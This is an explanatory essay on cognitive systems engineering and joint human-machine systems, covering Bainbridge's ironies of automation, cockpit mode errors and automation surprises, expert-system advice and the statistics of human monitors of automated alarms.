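# Joint Cognitive Systems and Automation as a Team Player

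## What problem was cognitive systems engineering meant to solve?

Cognitive systems engineering is the study of how people and machines together control complicated and often dangerous processes, such as an airliner in flight or a nuclear reactor. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel and the American psychologist David Woods founded the field in the early 1980s. Before then, engineers and psychologists had mostly studied the operator and the equipment separately. Hollnagel and Woods proposed to analyse the two as one joint cognitive system and to ask how well the whole performs.

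Cognitive systems engineering was a response to problems with automation, meaning any machine that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Designers had added a great deal of automation to control rooms and cockpits, partly in the hope of eliminating human error. Some errors did go away, but less familiar kinds of accidents appeared. The equipment worked as designed and the operators were trained and experienced, yet together they lost control. Investigators who looked at the person and the machine separately could blame one or the other, but this explained little.

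### The operator becomes a supervisor

Pilots once controlled an aircraft by moving the flight controls and throttles more or less continuously. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000), a research report written at the US Air Force's staff college, explained that automation does most of that work between take-off and landing in a modern transport aircraft. The pilot enters a heading, an altitude or a whole route into a flight management computer or an autopilot panel, and software turns those targets into commands for the servos that move the control surfaces. Engineers call this supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five roles: planning what the automation should do, "teaching" it by entering instructions, monitoring the result, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened.

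Each role brings its own opportunities for error. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a descent at an angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, and in that mode the same entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. Psychologists call this a mode error. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA, pointed out that it takes two parties to produce one: a user who loses track of the current setting, and a device that treats the same input differently from one setting to the next. (Nadine Sarter, an aviation researcher, ran many of the cockpit studies with Woods.)

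Automation was still worthwhile. Olson put the accident rate in air travel at under two per million departures and credited automation with large savings in fuel and crew, since airlines no longer needed a navigator or a flight engineer. But researchers were puzzled that the accident rate had barely improved in the fifteen years before he wrote, although manufacturers kept adding equipment, including devices that warn of terrain and other aircraft. The errors had also changed. Pilots made fewer wrong control movements but more often failed to step in when they should have.

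### Dividing the work by lists

The usual method for deciding what to automate goes back to Paul Fitts, an American psychologist and a pioneer of human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment to its users. In 1951 Fitts proposed that designers break a job into its essential functions and assign each to a person or a machine by comparing their abilities. He rated people higher on improvisation and judgement, and machines higher on speed, force and repetition. Later writers nicknamed such comparisons MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and they call this way of dividing work function allocation.

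Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object that the comparison favoured the machine from the start. Engineers applied their powerful vocabulary for machinery to people, which made people look like slow and unreliable components. Hollnagel has criticised this tradition for four decades and is not a neutral source. Still, Fitts did write of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine", and the remedies Hollnagel and Dekker trace to him follow from that view: training the person to suit the equipment, designing the equipment to suit the person's natural abilities, or replacing the person with automation.

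Even without its unflattering picture of people, the method would be flawed, because it assumes that a designer can give one task in a job to a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Researchers call this belief the substitution myth. For example, a pilot who holds an altitude by hand watches the altimeter and feels through the controls how the aircraft is handling. An autopilot will probably hold the altitude more exactly, but the pilot loses that feel and gains several tasks that weren't on the original list: choosing a mode, entering a target, checking that the autopilot has accepted it and continuing to check that the aircraft follows it.

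The belief fails most plainly on workload. Designers often justified cockpit automation by the effort it would save, yet the research that Olson reviewed found that it shifted pilots' work to other phases of flight, with little change in the total. Automation relieved pilots in the cruise, when they had little to do anyway, and gave them more to do on departure and arrival, when air traffic controllers keep changing routes and altitudes and pilots have to type in each change. Earl Wiener, who studied these cockpits for NASA, called this "clumsy automation". Woods and Sarter gave a general reason for it. When a process runs into trouble, the people in charge need more information, communication and attention all at once, so operating the automation tends to take extra effort just when they have the least to spare.

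Experiments from around 1980 gave mixed results on whether automation improves performance. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited one in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well. In another, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Automation can therefore help a great deal under heavy load, but a designer cannot learn when it will help from a table that lists the abilities of people and computers separately. Bainbridge, following Wiener and others, judged the Fitts approach "no longer sufficient" because it ignored how person and computer would fit together and how the person would stay skilled and motivated.

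### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied process control, the running of plants such as chemical works and power stations. Her five-page paper remains the best-known statement of the problem. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate him, but then leaves him, in her words, "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks don't add up to a sensible job, since they weren't chosen to suit a person's abilities, and often nobody has thought about what support the operator needs to do them.

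In practice, operators are left with two duties, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge began with taking over. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, in a few actions, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now control the plant like a beginner. If the readings begin to swing after such a person takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant or the operator is the cause. And since people take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

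Operators' knowledge also suffers when a plant is automated. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need a picture of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. She also recorded a worry that the first automated plants depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, skills that the next generation would have no chance to acquire.

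Monitoring may be worse, although it sounds easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install computers to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. At best the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" where the company had automated because human judgement was not good enough, since she saw no basis there even for judging the results.

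Monitoring an automated process is also unpleasant work, because it is dull and carries heavy responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

Bainbridge limited her argument to certain kinds of process. If stopping the plant is cheap and simple, the automation can stop it. If a failure unfolds within seconds, as in some reactors, no person can respond in time, so the response has to be automatic and reliable. Where engineers cannot achieve that and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The ironies apply to the cases in between, such as an aircraft in flight, where someone must keep the process going and has a little time to do it. For these cases she suggested regular periods of hands-on control or practice in simulators. But no simulator can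 reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, and operators get less practice on the job as the automation becomes more reliable. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge reasoned from scattered studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and she did not measure how often the problems she described led to harm. Later experience in aviation has nonetheless tended to support her argument. At a meeting reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by flying it manually, yet normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Woods, a speaker there, replied that specialists had been pointing to the problem since 1996.

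### Three Mile Island and the control room

The founders of cognitive systems engineering came to the subject through nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The safety theories of the time could not explain how trained operators had become so confused about what was happening inside the plant. Describing each part separately did not help much, because the confusion had arisen from the interaction between the operators and the instruments they used to monitor the reactor.

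After the accident, Hollnagel worked with the engineer Jens Rasmussen at Risø, a Danish national laboratory, on how nuclear operators think. According to Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, the group had plenty of evidence, but it came in different forms, including event reports, interviews after incidents, and recordings from training and research simulators. Their method, published in 1981, combined this evidence in stages. Analysts first arranged everything from one event on a timeline. They then described what the operator had done in general terms, such as a strategy for gathering information, and compared many cases to find what recurred. Finally, they removed the details of the particular plant, which left an account of how competent operators handle that class of situation. Designers could work in reverse from the general account to predict how a new display or tool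 would change the work. Hollnagel told Sanderson that the group meant the method as a practical tool for engineers, not as a formal model for academics.

Woods finished his doctorate in 1979 and went to work for Westinghouse, where he spent nine years on research that included control-room displays for power plants, before moving to Ohio State University. He and Hollnagel were publishing together by 1982. The Three Mile Island accident made the work urgent, but Sanderson traces its ideas to European research on operators and machines in the preceding decade.

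The field takes its name from *Cognitive systems engineering*, published in 1983 and reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999). Hollnagel and Woods argue that an analyst cannot understand people and machines together by taking them apart as one would a mechanism. Studies of human-machine systems had concentrated on physical and physiological matters, such as whether an operator can reach a lever or read a dial. They wanted to describe what the operator and the machine know, plan and adjust. Everyone accepted that operators carry a model of the machine in their heads. Hollnagel and Woods added that the machine also has an image of the operator, in the sense that any control system embodies its designer's assumptions about what the user knows, wants and will do next. The designer's task is to make those assumptions match the real user.

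### The runway change

Much of the best evidence for this view came later, from cockpits. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) had pilots fly a full simulated flight on the Airbus A320, then among the most automated airliners. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) recount one episode from that study in detail in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a chapter Woods co-authored.

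A pilot is preparing to descend. Air traffic control clears the flight for an instrument landing on runway 24 Left and sets altitude limits for several points along the way. The pilot enters the runway and the limits into the flight computer. Shortly afterwards, equipment on the ground fails, and the controller clears the flight for the parallel runway, 24 Right. The altitude limits still apply. When the pilot enters the new runway, the computer acknowledges it and starts working towards the new target, but it also deletes every altitude limit entered for the original approach. It displays no message about the deletion. The only sign is that two indications tied to the limits are no longer on the display. Unless the pilot notices and steps in, the aircraft will break the limits on its way down.

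Eighteen experienced pilots flew this scenario. Four never noticed or never understood what the automation had done. The other fourteen noticed at some point, but twelve of them could not recover before the aircraft exceeded the limits. In total, sixteen of the eighteen pilots (89 per cent) failed to stay within the limits.

Most of the pilots did notice, but too late, so those figures do not fit an explanation based on inattention. Woods and Sarter had found the same pattern across several earlier studies. Crews usually discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, and seldom from the displays that show what the automation is doing. By then there may be little time left to correct it. Telling pilots to look harder is unlikely to help much. Olson explained that they tend to check the indications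 that should confirm what they expect, and nobody expects a change of runway to erase the altitudes.

The software worked as designed. Olson described the same behaviour in the Boeing 757 and some other Boeing aircraft. The flight computer has no information about why the pilot is changing runways. Often the change means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old altitudes wrong, so the designers had the computer clear them. When the pilot sidesteps to a parallel runway, the same rule removes limits that the controller still expects the pilot to observe. The rule is a concrete example of the "image of the operator", since it relies on a guess about what the pilot wants that suits one kind of runway change but not another.

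The study showed that experienced pilots using automation that worked as intended could fail nearly every time at a task they plainly knew how to do, which was awkward for the designers of the time. But it tested only eighteen pilots, in a scenario the researchers wrote, so its failure rate does not estimate how often pilots fail on ordinary flights. Woods and Sarter reported that such breakdowns occur only occasionally in service and usually do no harm, largely because pilots have learned to work around the equipment. They also suspected that the newer aircraft left more room for late or missing interventions than earlier designs had, possibly because the automation did more on its own and its functions were more tightly linked. Klein and colleagues remark that a human crew member would have known the altitude limits still applied. That is a reasonable expectation, but it does not come from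 a measured comparison with a human partner.

### Surprises, and whom to blame for them

The runway episode is an example of an automation surprise, in which automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Woods and Sarter collected the questions pilots ask at such moments: "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?", "How did I get into this mode?" They found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of how it works has gaps, and the displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next.

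In their report, Woods and Sarter also protested against how the industry discussed accidents. Tabulations attributed some 70 to 75 per cent of aviation mishaps at least partly to human performance, and many readers took the figure as a reason to retrain pilots or impose more procedures on them. A speaker from Airbus blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of aircraft that had nothing wrong with them, and complained about human factors specialists who opposed automation as such. Woods and Sarter proposed that the problem was a breakdown in coordination between crew and automation, rather than human error or too much automation. They warned that shifting the blame from the pilot to the designer would not be progress.

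The crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya in April 1994, which Olson recounts, shows why they wanted another category. During the approach, the copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots, still trying to land, pushed it down. They could not work out what was opposing them, and on that model at that time, pressure on the controls did not override the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up until it was almost vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A small mistake became a disaster because the crew could neither see what the automation was set to do nor get it to stop. Blaming only the copilot's slip or the design of the override would miss this, because the slip was recoverable and the autopilot was doing what its mode required.

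The category also has a weakness. Serious accidents nearly always have several contributors, as Woods and Sarter say themselves, so an investigator who looks for poor coordination will usually find some. The label is useful when it points to something a designer could change, as it does at Nagoya and in the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Hollnagel and Dekker cite as a recent case. The manufacturer had added software to smooth out the differences from earlier 737s and insisted that pilots moving to the new model needed no training. The pilots did not know about this software, which pushed the nose down.

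### Trouble that the autopilot hides

Automation can cause trouble by working against the crew, as it did at Nagoya, but also by compensating so well that they don't notice a growing problem. Suppose ice builds up unevenly on the wings, so that one side gives less lift than the other and the aircraft begins to roll. The autopilot applies a little correction to keep the wings level, then more as more ice forms. As Klein and colleagues describe it, nothing in the cockpit shows whether the autopilot is doing nothing, a little or nearly all it can. The flight looks normal until the correction approaches its limit. Then the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly, without having followed how it got that way, and may temporarily lose control. Researchers call this a bumpy transfer of control.

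An engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 off San Francisco while the aircraft was above the altitude it could hold on three engines. The aircraft slowed, and the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, but the crew had difficulty telling how much. When they disconnected the autopilot, they were surprised by the effort that level flight now required. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered, according to Olson.

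Bainbridge had foreseen this in 1983, when she wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. She wrote that automation should fail obviously, because a gradual failure is hard for the person monitoring the system to spot. She therefore advised against copying "graceful degradation", the ability to get worse gradually instead of stopping abruptly, which the Fitts lists had counted as a human strength.

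Human teams manage the problem without much thought. A pilot who has to hold the controls further and further over will mention it, or a colleague will see the effort and ask. Automation is usually given an alarm with a fixed threshold instead. Woods and Sarter explain that designers tend to set the threshold too low, so that the alarm goes off constantly, or too high, so that it comes too late to help. A sound that plays whenever the autopilot is correcting is no better, and according to Klein and colleagues, practitioners usually remove such warnings as a nuisance. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, would describe the general remedy as observability and directability, meaning that people can see what automation is doing and redirect it. In the icing case, the crew needs to see that the autopilot is having difficulty while it is still succeeding.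 How much difficulty counts as unusual depends on the weather, the phase of flight and what else the crew has to attend to.

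## What makes people and machines one joint cognitive system?

Before Hollnagel and Woods could study a crew and its autopilot as one system, they had to define that kind of system, and their definition changed over two decades.

*Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (Flach, 2017) quotes Hollnagel and Woods's early definition of a cognitive system in full. Such a system produces "intelligent action", meaning it pursues goals, manipulates symbols and uses knowledge of the world for guidance. It also has some knowledge of itself, so it can plan, revise the plan and view a problem in more than one way. Both its expectations and the signals it receives shape what it does. Hollnagel and Woods thought that people were obviously cognitive systems, that machines were "potentially if not actually" cognitive systems, and that a person and a machine regarded as a whole were definitely a cognitive system.

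They returned to the definition in *Joint Cognitive Systems*, a two-volume book published in 2005 and 2006. It defines a cognitive system as one that can learn from experience and adjust what it does to reach "specific anti-entropic ends" (quoted in *Cognitive systems*, Bade's 2008 review of both volumes). Entropy is a measure of disorder, which tends to increase when things are left alone: a reactor's temperature drifts, or an aircraft wanders off its heading. Anti-entropic behaviour resists that drift. On a web page about the field, Hollnagel says more plainly that a cognitive system performs in an orderly manner and can therefore control what it does. It can be in control without producing anything, as a tightrope walker is.

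The early definition was partly about what goes on inside the system, while the later one concerns behaviour that an observer can see. Woods had already dropped symbols from the version he published in 1985. Since the 1970s, Hollnagel had criticised the theory that the mind is a processor that takes in information and puts out responses. The later definition is based on control and does not need that theory. It also includes animals, organisations and some machines, whatever their inner workings.

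Hollnagel defines a joint cognitive system as "two or more systems considered together", at least one of which is a cognitive system. The machine therefore doesn't have to be a cognitive system itself. Sanderson notes that the other part can be a simple object or even a rule, so a nurse and the written protocol she works from form a joint cognitive system.

### Where the system ends

Hollnagel defines a joint system by what it does rather than by its parts. Its boundary therefore depends on its purpose, which is usually the purpose of its human part, and on what the analyst wants to know. To find out why the altitude limits vanished in the runway change that caught out sixteen of eighteen pilots, an analyst can draw the boundary around the pilot and the flight computer. To find out why crews receive a new runway so late, the analyst has to include the controller and the ground equipment that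 failed. Either boundary is legitimate if the analyst states it.

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, define the joint cognitive system very broadly, including whole communities of practitioners, the organisation they work for and aids as simple as paper notes. They cite a study by Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, who attributed the reliability of British air traffic control to how controllers, chiefs and assistants cooperated and kept one another engaged with the work. The equipment could hardly explain it, since it failed regularly for several months of the fieldwork. The rules didn't cover every circumstance, and the controllers, though highly skilled, were as prone to error as anyone else. This is an interpretation of field observations, and an experimenter would want to see reliability fall when cooperation did. Still, it is hard to explain how the service stayed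 reliable with broken equipment by looking only at the separate parts.

In the 2005 book, Hollnagel and Woods write of "co-agency" instead of interaction. Interaction suggests two separate things that exchange messages, and it draws a designer's attention to the screen and keyboard between them. Co-agency means that the person and the machine act together on something else, such as an aircraft's flight path. A pilot may read every display and press every key correctly while pilot and machine together still lose control of the descent. Hollnagel and Lind had taken a similar approach in an early paper on control theory. They described a process with inputs that a decision-maker can manipulate and outputs that give information about its state. They left open whether the decision-maker was a person, a computer or both. This approach lets a designer work out what has to stay under control before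 dividing the work.

According to Flach, Hollnagel noted that the name "cognitive systems engineering" can mean either ordinary systems engineering with some psychology added or the engineering of cognitive systems. Hollnagel and Woods meant the latter, but Flach complains that many people still break the system into parts and apply the usual techniques to the human part. The idea that people and technology form a unity is older than the field. Norros and Salo (2009), in *Design of joint systems*, remark that it is "as such not new" and ask why it had become so appealing.

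People and machines also need something to work on, so Woods described cognitive work as a triad of agents, artefacts and the external world, with its demands, constraints and changes. Sanderson explains that nobody can study the three separately and then add up the results. One of her examples is Xiao's study of anaesthetists. Every patient is different, and the monitoring equipment gives only a partial view of the patient's condition. Before an operation, the anaesthetists filled syringes and laid them out systematically. In the operating theatre, the syringes served as reminders and left less to do later. Someone who studied only the equipment might mistake this for tidiness, and a laboratory test of the anaesthetists' memory would miss it altogether.

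The triad also implies that research evidence should come from qualified people who face realistic demands and use the tools of their trade. Such studies are expensive, which is probably one reason so many in this field are small.

### Tools that amplify and tools that interpret

Hollnagel and Woods distinguish two relations between people and tools, following the philosopher Don Ihde. In an embodiment relation, the tool amplifies the person's abilities, and the person perceives and acts on the world through it, as with a pair of binoculars. In a hermeneutic relation, the tool stands between the person and the world, and the person reads the tool's representation of the world, as when an operator knows a reactor only through a computer's summary. In the passages that Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods warn that such an operator may have only shallow knowledge, which depends on how the display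 presents the process. If the display leaves something out, the operator has little to check it against.

Hollnagel and Woods preferred amplification because of a principle from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. To keep a process steady, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances that may occur, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. A tool that amplifies adds its own range of responses to the operator's, so the two together can control more. But Hollnagel and Woods expected that the more sophisticated a computer is, the more likely people are to use it as an interpreter instead.

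Amplification can be hard to achieve. Nobody can look into a reactor core, so every reading from one involves some interpretation, and the distinction between amplification and interpretation is a matter of degree. A display that shows the temperatures alongside the computer's diagnosis gives the operator more information than the diagnosis alone.

Simpler interfaces don't necessarily help. Hollnagel and Woods argue that a short menu makes it easier to do the tasks its designer anticipated but makes everything else harder or impossible, so users have to behave like automata. They were also sceptical of interfaces that adapt to the user. They wrote in 2005 that people adapt well to one another because each is a good model of the other, and that machines were unlikely to become good models of their users in the foreseeable future. That forecast is now largely out of date, because language models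 adjust to a user's vocabulary and purpose in subjects that no designer specified. However, their fluency probably makes users more tempted to let the machine do the interpreting.

### Degrees of control

If control is what makes a system cognitive, an analyst needs a way to describe how much control a system has. Hollnagel proposed one in 1993, the contextual control model. He thought earlier models, which treated an operator's thinking as a fixed procedure from noticing a signal to choosing an action, could not explain how flexibly operators behave. In his model, an operator has a stock of possible actions and of plans, rules and habits for choosing among them. How well the operator can use them depends on the situation, especially on how much time there seems to be.

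Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, describe its four modes:

- **Scrambled:** the operator acts without a plan, on impulse or even in panic, and makes the most errors.
- **Opportunistic:** whatever stands out, such as an alarm or a flashing light, prompts the next action, and the operator falls back on habit. People sometimes also work this way to explore an unusual problem.
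- **Tactical:** the operator follows known rules and procedures, but plans only a short way ahead.
- **Strategic:** the operator considers long-term goals and how each action will affect what is possible later.

The results of an action affect the operator's control mode. In the scrambled mode, a wrong action uses up time that already felt short, which makes panic more likely. A correct action brings the goal closer, so the operator feels there is more time, and control improves.

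Stanton and colleagues ran what they call the first independent test of the model. Twenty-four teams of four people spent about an hour running a simulated gas network. Each person controlled one area and had to keep its pressure between 10 and 38 bar while demand changed without warning. The best solutions required coordination, because changes to the overall flow were expensive. Half the teams worked in one place, and the others worked apart with telephone and video links. Half had a three-dimensional picture of the network, while the others saw a hexagon that changed shape as the network's predicted state moved away from the ideal. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to a mode.

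The model predicts that teams will move only between neighbouring modes, and only five of the 280 changes of mode skipped one. The coding method weakens this evidence, because the modes form a scale and a coder who is unsure about a minute will tend to pick a category next to the last one. Stanton and colleagues concede that their scheme may explain why no team jumped between strategic and scrambled. A second researcher coded three tapes and agreed closely with the first. However, about three-quarters of the participants were students, and just over half had no practical engineering experience.

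Teams that worked in one place spent more time in the tactical mode, while teams that worked apart with the three-dimensional display spent more time in the scrambled mode. The groups did not differ in experience, so a team's control seems to have depended on where its members sat and what they could see, as well as on who they were. This makes the differences relevant to the joint-system view.

### The machine that offers an answer

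People can also lose control when their machine is usually right. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods examined a hypothetical program modelled on the expert systems of the time, which used specialists' knowledge to diagnose a disease or a fault. The user starts a session and supplies the data the program asks for. The program then offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides, sometimes after asking for an explanation. Developers judged such programs by whether their solutions were usually correct.

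In the joint system Woods described, the program solves the problem, while the person gathers its data and filters out its mistakes. He wrote that designers were, in effect, using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment. When users resisted, developers treated their resistance as a problem of "user acceptance" and looked for ways around it. One proposal was to let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them.

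The person remained responsible for the outcome and could in principle overrule the program, but Woods doubted that this authority meant much in practice. Someone who has had no part in the reasoning and can only accept or reject the result may start looking for grounds to reject everything, or may never override the program because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind". Doctors who refer a patient to a specialist mostly avoid it, because the specialist usually takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

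Hindsight makes the bind worse, as Woods and colleagues later explained. Users are wrong if they ignore advice that turns out to be correct, if they follow advice that turns out to be bad, or if they rightly distrust the machine but then fail to solve the problem themselves. Woods and colleagues describe the same bind at a nuclear power plant where no expert system was involved. Managers there demanded that staff follow written procedures exactly, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Staff could get into trouble for following a bad procedure or for departing from it, and coped by "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". This kind of bind comes from how the organisation divides authority, so better software alone would not fix it.

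It is also difficult to judge someone else's solution. Woods found that researchers knew very little about how well people detect a machine's errors. The user could solve the problem independently and compare answers, but this duplicates the work, and a user who reasons in the same way as the machine may make the same mistakes. A user who stops solving problems will also lose the expertise needed to recognise a bad solution, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their manual skill. Woods quotes a description of chip designers whose layout program was designed to do the whole job without their help. When it left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to finish the work without knowing why the program had placed the other parts as it had, and had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

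Explanations could help, but Woods had heard developers worry that a series of them would reveal enough of a program's rules to help competitors. Some also feared that an employee who learned too much from the program might leave and compete with the company.

Woods looked for a better model of advice in Alty and Coombs's studies of people who advised computer users at universities. In unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser asked for particular facts, considered them and announced a solution, much as an expert system would. The solution usually worked, but often for a narrower problem than the user had. In the better consultations, adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a machine should help a person reach a decision, for example by warning of side effects or answering questions about what would happen if the person did something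 else. Some researchers were already building programs that criticised a physician's plan instead of producing their own. Woods later condensed his point into a "First Law of Cooperative Systems", which Bade quotes: if either party does all the work, the two are not cooperating.

Woods based his argument on a hypothetical program and a modest number of studies. He also assumed that the user nearly always knows something useful that the machine doesn't. If that is false, his argument may favour removing the person, because he acknowledged that a person who filters the machine's output poorly can make the joint system perform worse than the machine alone.

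### Two decision-makers in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this filtering mathematically. In their model, an automatic monitor raises an alarm, and a person then decides whether the danger is real. They used signal detection theory, which separates a detector's sensitivity (how well it distinguishes danger from safety) from its criterion (how much evidence it needs before it sounds the alarm). Lowering the criterion catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms, and it leaves sensitivity unchanged.

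Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of cases are dangerous. At an eager setting, a monitor detects 95 per cent of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the safe cases. At a stricter setting, the same monitor detects about 83 per cent of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the safe cases. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the results are as follows:

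| | Eager setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers detected | 95 | 83 |
| Dangers missed | 5 | 17 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Total alarms | 590 | 182 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16% | 46% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. The share of alarms that are right is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of cases that are dangerous, *h* is the share of dangers detected and *f* is the share of safe cases that set off the alarm. At the eager setting, the monitor classifies 95 per cent of all cases correctly, yet about five out of six of its alarms are false because safe cases are so much more common.

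At the eager setting, the person judging the alarms could dismiss every one without looking and be right 84 per cent of the time, but would let 95 dangers through. People tend to respond slowly, or not at all, to warnings that are mostly false.

Even a conscientious operator may not have time to check every alarm. Suppose the operator can check 200 alarms and judges each one perfectly. The eager setting produces 590 alarms, so an operator who picks 200 at random will find about 32 real dangers. The strict setting produces few enough alarms for the operator to check them all and find the 83 real dangers among them. With time to check 590 alarms, the operator would find 95 dangers at the eager setting, compared with 83 at the strict one. The best setting for the monitor therefore depends on how busy the operator is.

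Designers usually set an automated monitor's alarm threshold to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the monitor by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best setting for the monitor and the person together. Adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload can greatly improve their joint performance. But a stricter threshold also misses more dangers, and an operator who looks only when an alarm sounds will not find them. Whether fewer false alarms justify more missed dangers depends on how much harm a missed danger does and whether anyone is also watching the process directly.

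The example also supports Woods's view that a machine's output is more useful as evidence than as a solution to accept or reject. An alarm that is right one time in six is too unreliable to accept on its own, but it raises the probability of danger from 1 to 16 per cent, which is a good reason to look further. How much the operator's own check adds depends on where the information comes from. In Sorkin and Woods's model, the person and the automatic monitor each observe a noisy channel, and the two channels are partially correlated, so what misleads one will sometimes mislead the other. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the operator's agreement with the alarm adds very little evidence of danger.

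### Does the definition exclude anything?

A person cutting paper with scissors is a joint cognitive system, and so are two people working together. Hollnagel accepts that practically all activities in industrialised societies involve such systems. A term that covers so much arguably explains very little. It doesn't distinguish good partnerships from bad ones, since the pilots and flight computers that lost the altitude limits were as much joint systems as those that kept them.

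The definition excludes, for example, a person acting without any artefact or partner, or two pieces of equipment that cannot control what they do. In practice, according to a summary of Hollnagel and Woods by Gordon Baxter of the University of St Andrews, the field's practitioners concentrate on systems with at least one of three characteristics: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable to its users, or events unfold at a pace the user doesn't set. Cockpit automation often has all three, while scissors have none.

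That reply narrows the subject but does not show that the concept is useful. A better defence is that "joint cognitive system" is a unit of analysis, much as a population is in biology. It should be judged by whether it leads to findings that a study of the parts would miss. For example, testing the monitor alone would never reveal the best alarm criterion for the monitor and its operator together.

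The concept's breadth is also useful in practice, because it covers both a single operator and an entire emergency service. Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, object that current models of human-automation interaction, including those meant for teamwork, tend to assume one person and one machine. Responding to a wildfire or a pandemic takes many scattered teams and a great deal of technology. Naikar and colleagues expect that as AI systems become able to do more of the tasks people do, work will need to shift between people and AI as circumstances change. With a concept this broad, though, analysts have to set the system's boundary before looking for the cause of a failure, because otherwise they can always widen the system until it includes one.

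## What does working together demand of people?

The pilots and the flight computers that deleted the pilots' altitude limits formed a joint cognitive system, but a poor one. To find out what a good one needs, Klein and colleagues studied how people coordinate with each other, starting from the work of Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, treats conversation as something people do together rather than as messages that one person sends and another receives. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use two pianists playing a Mozart duet to illustrate what doing something together requires. The pianists have to play the same piece and match each other's tempo, loudness and entrances as they go.

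Klein and colleagues wanted to extend this account to other kinds of work, but they warned that any single analogy can mislead. People in conversation take turns and build on what the others have said, but unlike many teams, they seldom follow a detailed plan, take orders from a leader or have to act at exactly the same moment. So Klein and colleagues also looked at relay races, driving in traffic and high-school football coaching. Their theory comes from comparing such examples and from incidents that some of them had studied earlier. Investigators can use it to decide what to look for, but it makes few predictions precise enough to test.

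### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues set two criteria for joint activity: the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, and two researchers who each write half of a paper and combine the halves at the end have worked in parallel, not jointly. People need not be enthusiastic about working together. They may do it because no one has all the skills needed, it is faster, a colleague may catch their mistakes, or the boss told them to.

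People who work together in this sense enter into what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to do the extra work that coordination requires. Each party accepts some limits on its own short-term aims and agrees to be reasonably predictable, acknowledge signals, help repair misunderstandings and tell the others before dropping out. Even two people in a furious argument keep to a Basic Compact while they want the argument to continue. The parties have to keep renewing the agreement, and it can be strong or weak. Members of an international peacekeeping mission, for example, may find it hard to maintain, and some teams choose simpler plans because they know they cannot manage complicated ones.

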